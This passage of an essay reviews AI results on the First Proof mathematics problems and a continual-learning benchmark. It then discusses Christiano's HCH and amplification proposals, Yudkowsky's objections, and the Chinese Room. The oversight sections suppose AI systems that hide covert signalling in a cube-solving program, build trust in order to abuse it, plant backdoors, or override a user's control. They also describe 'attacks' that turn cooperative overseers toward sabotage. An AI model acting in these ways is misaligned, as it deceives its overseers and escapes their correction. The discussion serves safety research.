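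ChatGPT's results show that a successful line of reasoning can be short. It took about 39 minutes per problem on average and never wrote more than about 60,000 tokens on one, so it didn't need notes or successors. ProofCouncil and Moonshot relied mainly on the same model but used it far more.

The extra work seems to have helped ProofCouncil. It wrote less than half a million tokens on each of four problems and solved all of them, as ChatGPT did. On each of the other five it wrote between 1.6 and 6.4 million tokens, and it solved two that no other system solved. One of those proofs, about the long-term behaviour of an equation with random noise, took a different approach from the human proof and proved a stronger intermediate result. But Moonshot spent even more money and solved the same five problems as ChatGPT. With ten problems and one attempt at each, some of the difference may be luck.

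### Months of work and sixty thousand tokens

Before the test, most of the mathematicians who contributed problems estimated how hard their problems were, usually from how long a solution had taken. These estimates don't predict the results well.

| Problem | Human time | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7: whether a certain space has holes | 3 to 4 hours | All four |
| 1: structures whose symmetries a computer can find | Several days | All but Momus |
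| 4: maps between four-dimensional boxes | A third of the working time over two weeks | None |
| 10: an algebra built from a graph | 2 to 3 weeks for a strong graduate student | None |
| 5: an equation with random noise | 4 to 5 weeks | ProofCouncil |
| 6: weighted trees | 4 to 5 months | Moonshot and ChatGPT |

Problem 6 took two mathematicians several months of serious effort, spread over three years. ChatGPT proved the result for $11, using the same general strategy. All three referees found the proof complete, though one complained that it left out the ideas that explain why it works. In this case, a proof that took people months to find did not require a chain of thought that long.

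However, this comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the mathematicians spent part of their time finding out what to prove. They had set out to prove a well-known conjecture and realised only in their second attempt that they could prove something stronger. ChatGPT started with that stronger statement and the information that it was true.

In *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* (Moskowitz), Srivastava divides mathematics into asking questions, developing frameworks to answer them, and solving them. He thinks AI has shown ability only at the last. A colleague of his had AI generate 100 questions over a few months, and one was really good.

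By contrast, every system failed on Problem 4, which Larry Guth contributed and had spent perhaps thirty hours on. ProofCouncil wrote 6.4 million tokens and made real progress in the first half of its proof, but reduced the rest to a complicated inequality that it couldn't prove. The referees found some of Guth's ideas in the proof but not the most original one. ChatGPT cited a paper for a theorem that would have settled the problem at once, but the paper doesn't contain that theorem.

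### What the models already know

As in the experiments with segmented reasoning, the models already had much of the relevant knowledge in their weights, so these projects test how well agents carry out long tasks more than how well they learn a new field. The agents that translated Bun had to learn facts about that program, such as which data it needed to keep, but they didn't have to learn a new way of thinking about programs.

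The second First Proof problem shows how much this matters. A strip of paper twisted and joined at its ends to make a Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. Richard Schwartz proved this in a paper published in 2025, after the question had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he wrote a variant to which his theorem doesn't directly apply. Three systems solved it, and all three followed his published argument. Two used his labels for the parts of the diagram without citing his paper in that part of the proof.

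Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. A system that has his paper in its weights, or can find it online, is like that student, while Yudkowsky's agents are like someone who has never seen the proof.

A model can fail to use knowledge stored in its weights. The third problem is to determine when a weighted sum of random yes-or-no outcomes is likely enough to reach its average. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov solved part of it by noticing a connection with an almost 40-year-old conjecture in another area of mathematics. None of the four systems made this connection. ProofCouncil came very close, since its main tool was a version of the conjecture, but it didn't identify it as one. It therefore missed a published result that would have settled further cases, though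 it still passed because it had proved other cases.

A system could also make discoveries without being good at learning new fields. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a language model can have new insights even if it learns a new subject less efficiently than a mathematician. Someone who only wants answers may not care which ability produced them, but the First Proof results can't show whether short-context reasoners can acquire concepts that none of them started with.

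### Testing whether a model learns on the job

A benchmark that tests learning separately from knowledge needs tasks that training hasn't already covered and that a model can get better at with experience. A series of unrelated mathematics problems is unsuitable because solving the first does little to help a model solve the tenth. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes Continual Learning Bench, in which the tasks in each series share some hidden structure and the model gets feedback as it works through them.

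The benchmark runs every system twice. In one run the system keeps its notes, its earlier context or whatever else it uses as memory. In the other, it starts from nothing before each task. For task t, the gain is

gain(t) = score with memory(t) − score without memory(t)

Suppose memory raises one model's score from 80 to 82 and a weaker model's score from 50 to 70. The stronger model still scores higher, but the weaker one has learned more from experience.

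In one series, the model answers questions about an unfamiliar database. At first it has to send many queries to find out what the tables contain and how they relate. By the tenth question, a model that has learned the layout should need far fewer. Then some columns are removed and others renamed, so the model has to work out which of its knowledge still applies. Other series involve playing poker against opponents with weaknesses to exploit, predicting sales, identifying radio signals, working on an unfamiliar codebase and defining groups of patients for medical studies.

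CL-bench gives models the new rules in writing, while Asawa's tasks require models to discover them. But the discoveries are still mostly facts about one setting. A model that learns the layout of a database already understands what a database is, and it doesn't have to learn new concepts that build on each other. An agent that starts with arithmetic and has to understand the Hessian faces a much harder problem.

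Keeping all earlier experience in the context worked best. It beat more elaborate and expensive systems for managing the model's memory, both on total score and when Asawa compared gain with cost. Some failures look like what would happen in a relay with poor notes. In the sales task, a model learned that one forecast was too high and the next too low. It then went back to the high forecast instead of trying one in between, apparently having forgotten why it had changed it.

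In the medical task, a system with a notepad found definitions it needed but mistakenly decided that they belonged to a different study. A clearer label might have prevented this. A better understanding of the subject might have too, but a newcomer lacks that understanding and has to rely on the label.

Keeping everything in the context avoids handovers, so its success is little evidence that relying on notes works. It also stops working when the context is full. Asawa accepts that his tasks may have been too short to reach that limit, and plans longer ones.

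## Whether anyone understands when the work is split

Even if a tree of short-lived reasoners invented something like Hessian-free optimization, Yudkowsky would worry that its members might have produced it without understanding it. He argues that people can apply their good intentions only to things they understand, so a group of kind and honest people could build something harmful without any of them knowing.

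### The room and the stadium

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese. He sits in a room with a book of rules, and people outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols and, following the rules, passes back other symbols that form sensible answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's narrow conclusion was that a program can make a computer appear to understand language without giving it any real understanding. More broadly, he concluded that minds are not computer-like systems and must result from biological processes.

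Anatoly Dneprov's 1961 short story "The Game" puts a crowd in a similar position. According to the encyclopedia article *Chinese room*, people in a stadium act as the switches and memory cells of a computer, and together they translate a sentence of Portuguese, a language none of them knows.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes one answer to Searle, called the systems reply, which is that his thought experiment directs attention to the man when he is only part of a larger system. The man, the rules and the paper might together understand Chinese, just as a brain can understand English although no single nerve cell does.

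This allows an HCH tree to understand things that no node understands, which might seem to help HCH. Yudkowsky accepts that a tree could do this, but the possibility worries him. If the room understands Chinese and the man doesn't, the man can't make the room order the dish he would like. Letting him break the rules whenever his conscience tells him to wouldn't help, because he can't tell which symbol would turn a cruel answer into a kind one.

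Yudkowsky recalls that Christiano once described a group of people who each live for one day and pass each other the phone numbers of other members, while nobody has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing and perhaps not unfair.

### Where the harm would come from

Christiano argues that a system turns against its users only if something in it is searching for whatever scores best by a standard that differs from what the users want. He would therefore start with weak agents that don't search this way, combine them without introducing such a search, and repeat. He doesn't claim that a system made of well-meaning parts must itself be well-meaning.

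When a task is split, it is easy to optimize for an approximate goal by accident, as an example in Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* shows. A node asks one helper "What does the user want?" and another "What behavior is best according to those values?" These harmless-sounding questions can lead to a bad plan because the first answer is only an approximation, and the second helper looks for whatever fits it best. If the first helper reports that the user wants fewer interruptions, the best plan might block her sister's calls. It might also stop her from unblocking them, since that would lead to more interruptions.

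A system is corrigible, roughly, if it tries to help its users and leaves them in control. In the comments on Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano suggests a better question for the node to ask. It should give its best guess about the user's values and ask what to do given that guess. A helper can then reply that the node should check with the user first.

So the people at the nodes have to understand which questions lead to a dangerous search, but not the Hessian itself. This is much less to learn, and H could learn it before the first episode begins, but nobody has worked out yet which questions those are. Christiano says he expects this part to go well mainly because he expects researchers to make progress on the theory.

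Yudkowsky also fears that the group might find no way to solve hard problems except by running something like an evolutionary search for answers that its members approve of. Such a search could find answers that manipulate them. Christiano agrees that this would put them "back to square one". The danger is therefore greatest for a tree that lacks good ideas and has to rely on brute force instead.

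### Three ways to plan for ambulances

What people can do with their understanding matters more here than whether the room truly understands Chinese. For practical purposes, someone understands a plan if she can explain why it works, say what would happen if circumstances changed, and notice when it does something the people who asked for it wouldn't want.

Suppose an ambulance service wants to reduce its average response time, which it measures from the moment a dispatcher assigns an ambulance to a call. A tree of reasoners produces a plan that tells dispatchers to wait until an ambulance is nearby before assigning it. The measured average falls from twelve minutes to seven. But patients now wait nine minutes before a dispatcher assigns an ambulance, so help takes sixteen minutes to arrive.

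If the reasoners are like the people in the stadium, each might compare two numbers and pass on the smaller one. They can't explain the plan. They can answer some what-if questions, because someone can remove a bridge from the map and have them repeat the whole calculation. But they can't notice the longer wait, because they don't know the numbers are about ambulances.

Reasoners who have each read one entry in a concept library do better. One knows about queues and can explain why waiting for a closer ambulance shortens the drive. Another knows how the ambulance service measures response times. Each can answer questions about her own subject and honestly report that her part is correct. But the harm comes from combining the two parts, and nobody has the job of considering them together.

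A person at the top who can question any part of the work could find the problem quickly. She could ask how the plan saves five minutes, learn that dispatchers wait for an ambulance to come close, and then ask when the clock starts. She doesn't need to know the mathematics of queues, because she knows that a patient's wait begins with the phone call.

However, this worked only because someone could describe the trick briefly in words she knew. If it had depended on a property of the Hessian, she would not have understood the answer to her first question. A helper might also have told her, truthfully, that the plan "positions ambulances better", and she might have stopped asking.

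People often rely on others to understand things for them. A patient takes a drug because her doctor recommends it, and the doctor relies on the researchers who tested it. But the researchers had years to learn their subject, and would probably object if they saw someone misuse their results. In a tree of newcomers, there may be no such expert. The person at the top has to trust the group's procedure instead, so she needs to know how likely it was to catch a mistake or a trick.

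Yudkowsky gives an example of a trick that would be hard to catch. Someone asks an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The program solves every cube, but it also uses the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. Testing it on more cubes would not reveal the signals. Christiano's solution is to have an overseer who is smarter than the system and can see how it arrived at the program. In his training loop, the overseer is H with her assistants, and together they would have to know more than the system they are checking.

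### Knowing whatever a program knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define what such an overseer needs. A question-answering system is ascription universal if it is better informed than any computation that is simple enough relative to the system's resources. For HCH, this means roughly that a large enough tree could come to know whatever a given program knows.

Most programs don't state any beliefs, so an observer has to infer them from what the program does. For example, if a chess program gives up a knight to attack the king, an observer might assume it is trying to win and infer that it values the attack more than the knight. Christiano allows every reasonable method of inferring beliefs, and the tree has to do at least as well as all of them. An observer can find out what the tree believes by asking it.

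Being better informed can't mean being closer to the truth on every question, because even the best forecaster is sometimes unlucky. Christiano instead requires that

E[X | Φ] = E[E_A(X) | Φ]

where X is any quantity, E is what we ourselves expect, E_A(X) is the tree's estimate, and Φ is any simple fact about the beliefs of the tree and the program. Suppose we learn that the tree expects 40 mm of rain and the program expects 10 mm. If the condition holds, we should expect about 40 mm, because the program's forecast gives us no reason to depart from the tree's.

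A tree that met this condition would be hard to deceive. If a program proposed a computer design with a hidden way in for attackers and knew that the attack would work, the tree would know too. Christiano accepts that a program could still fool the tree by luck, if it relied on an assumption that seemed silly but turned out to be true.

He also sketches how HCH might learn what a program knows. Suppose training finds a program that is good at telling when Bob is lying, partly by using the rule that his eyes twitch more when he lies. People in the tree can check the rule against the training records. If Bob's eyes twitched during 30 of his 40 known lies and 6 of his 60 true statements (the numbers are invented), the rule is probably right, and they can work out that when his eyes twitch, he is lying about five times out of six.

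Other programs are much harder to understand. One of Christiano's examples predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers that must satisfy certain constraints. Each row might represent a fact about the world, but the rows have no labels. The tree would have to guess what they mean, then check whether its guess explained both the constraints and the accurate predictions. Christiano notes that an understandable argument for why such a method works could be far longer than the method itself, and he doesn't expect every good method to have one. He worries much more about programs that "just work" than about programs that use reasoning to design better ones.

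### Ramanujan's street

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* asks whether HCH could match the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for sudden flashes of insight. Someone once gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right, and the task is to find n and x.

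Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and had then asked himself which one.

Anyone who knows school algebra can check the answer in small steps. The numbers to the left of x add up to x(x − 1)/2. Twice this amount plus x must equal the sum of all the house numbers, n(n + 1)/2, so

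x² = n(n + 1)/2

If p = 2n + 1 and q = 2x, this becomes

p² − 2q² = 1

which is a case of a well-known equation called Pell's equation. Its solutions come from the continued fraction for √2:

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))

Cutting this off after more and more terms gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction p/q, starting with 3/2, gives a solution. Only 577/408 puts n in the right range, so the street has 288 houses and x is 204.

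HCH could easily verify each of these steps. The hard part is thinking of Pell's equation when the question is about houses. One reader of the post replied that an experienced mathematician could make this connection within a minute, because people who spend hundreds or thousands of hours on one area of mathematics learn to see such things quickly. Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan filled before he went to Cambridge, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. If so, Ramanujan may have relied on recognizing patterns, as a chess master does, but with far more of them. That would make his intuition less mysterious, though still very hard for a newcomer to acquire.

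Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. According to the post, explicit verbal steps are enough to check his results, but there is no reason to expect such steps to reproduce the intuition that led him to the results. An AI theorem-prover that reasoned as he did would be a hard test for HCH, which would have to know everything the prover knew.

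Checking proofs wouldn't be enough to pass this test. Suppose the prover lists a hundred formulas that it considers likely to be true, and the tree can prove sixty of them. The tree still needs good estimates for the other forty. If 95% of the prover's earlier formulas turned out to be true, the tree could give each new one a 95% chance. But a prover that was earning trust in order to abuse it later would have an equally good record. To tell the difference, the tree would need to know how the prover chooses its formulas.

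### What it would take to understand the prover

Another reader guessed that HCH would have to take the prover apart, work out why it succeeds and reason the same way. Christiano hopes this would take only a modest amount of extra work. In one version of his goal, a tree with some extra advice and a budget of kn, where k is a constant, should know everything a tree without the advice could know with a budget of n.

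The reader saw no reason why the work should grow only in proportion to the prover's running time. If the prover runs for a million steps and k is 10, the tree needs ten million steps to understand it. If the work grows with the square of the running time instead, the tree needs about a trillion. The people in the tree might even have to develop a new theory of how to judge unproved mathematical claims, and there is no obvious limit to how long that could take.

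Christiano also needs to keep the extra work small. He told Yudkowsky that a scheme even ten times slower than its competitors would be "almost totally doomed". Training might reduce this problem, since the final model could work quickly even if its overseers had needed a long time to understand it.

Another commenter suggested a weaker goal. The tree would have a fixed budget for understanding each program and would treat any program it couldn't understand within that budget as a problem. This would limit the work and give the group a reason to trust the programs it accepted. But the group might have to reject a prover like Ramanujan just because his methods took too long to explain, and a less careful competitor could then use the prover and get ahead.

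### How much each person should read

A person at the top usually understands a plan better if she can read more about it. But Christiano wants to keep messages very short, because a long message could contain what he calls an attack, which is something that makes a cooperative person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. The same argument would convince every copy of her, and each copy could pass it on.

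Christiano proposes showing people only messages so simple that testers could search for attacks among them in advance. A tester who generates a new message every 30 seconds would get through about 200,000 in a year, and ten testers would get through two million. He expects testers who deliberately look for attacks to find them at least ten to a thousand times as often as they would by chance. He feels fairly safe assuming that there is no attack among 10⁸ messages, but he doesn't feel safe assuming this for 10³⁰.

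In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders works out how short such messages would have to be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ messages cover every two-word phrase, and 10³⁰ cover every phrase of roughly seven words. Saunders calls someone working under this limit a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day and can read as much as she has time for.

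He also points out that if someone can receive only a limited number of messages, one could write down her response to each and replace her with the resulting table. So anyone who doubts that many copies of a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. Such a table would be much like the rulebook in Searle's room.

Christiano's argument for splitting questions makes this resemblance stronger. "When did this happen?" could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. The more questions a subquestion could belong to, the more common it is, and the more likely testers are to have tried it. He calculates that if each question leads to 16 subquestions, each subquestion must lose about five bits of information about where it came from, so in the simplest case it would fit 32 questions equally well. He doubts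 that his measure of complexity is the right one, but the argument depends on helpers being unable to guess what their work is for, which would also make it very difficult for them to notice misuse.

Short messages also prevent people from using skills they can't explain. A translator needs to see a whole sentence, but nobody would see one under this proposal, so the translations would get worse. After enough splitting, the group might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss if the group can still learn to use dictionaries, human translators and other outside help well.

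Dai thinks the group would also lose much of its ability to understand what users want. People interpret requests using knowledge they can't put into words, and they can apply that knowledge only if they see the whole request. He expects a group whose members see only fragments to take requests too literally and miss ambiguities. If a user asked it to make some money, it might hack into a bank without realising that she would object. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, not of loyalty, and that the group could probably learn to avoid it. Dai also doubts that consulting outside experts would solve the problem, because long messages from the group might corrupt them and short ones would leave out what they needed to know.

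Someone can understand some large things through very small messages. Christiano played three rounds of a debate game about what a picture showed. One player might say that it showed a cat because there were pointed ears, then that the edges of one ear met at 60 degrees. If the dispute came down to a single pixel, the judge could look at it. Christiano thinks the honest player can win this game quite easily. The judge learns that the picture shows a cat, and why, without seeing all of it. But the honest player had to see the whole picture to know that the ears were worth mentioning.

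Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's approach when he realised it was meant to use such short messages. He thinks high-bandwidth overseers could still be useful for limited tasks over a limited period, while researchers looked for something safer. Experiments with them are also a reasonable place to start, because if people can't do a task with fifteen minutes to read, they also won't be able to do it when they see only a few words.
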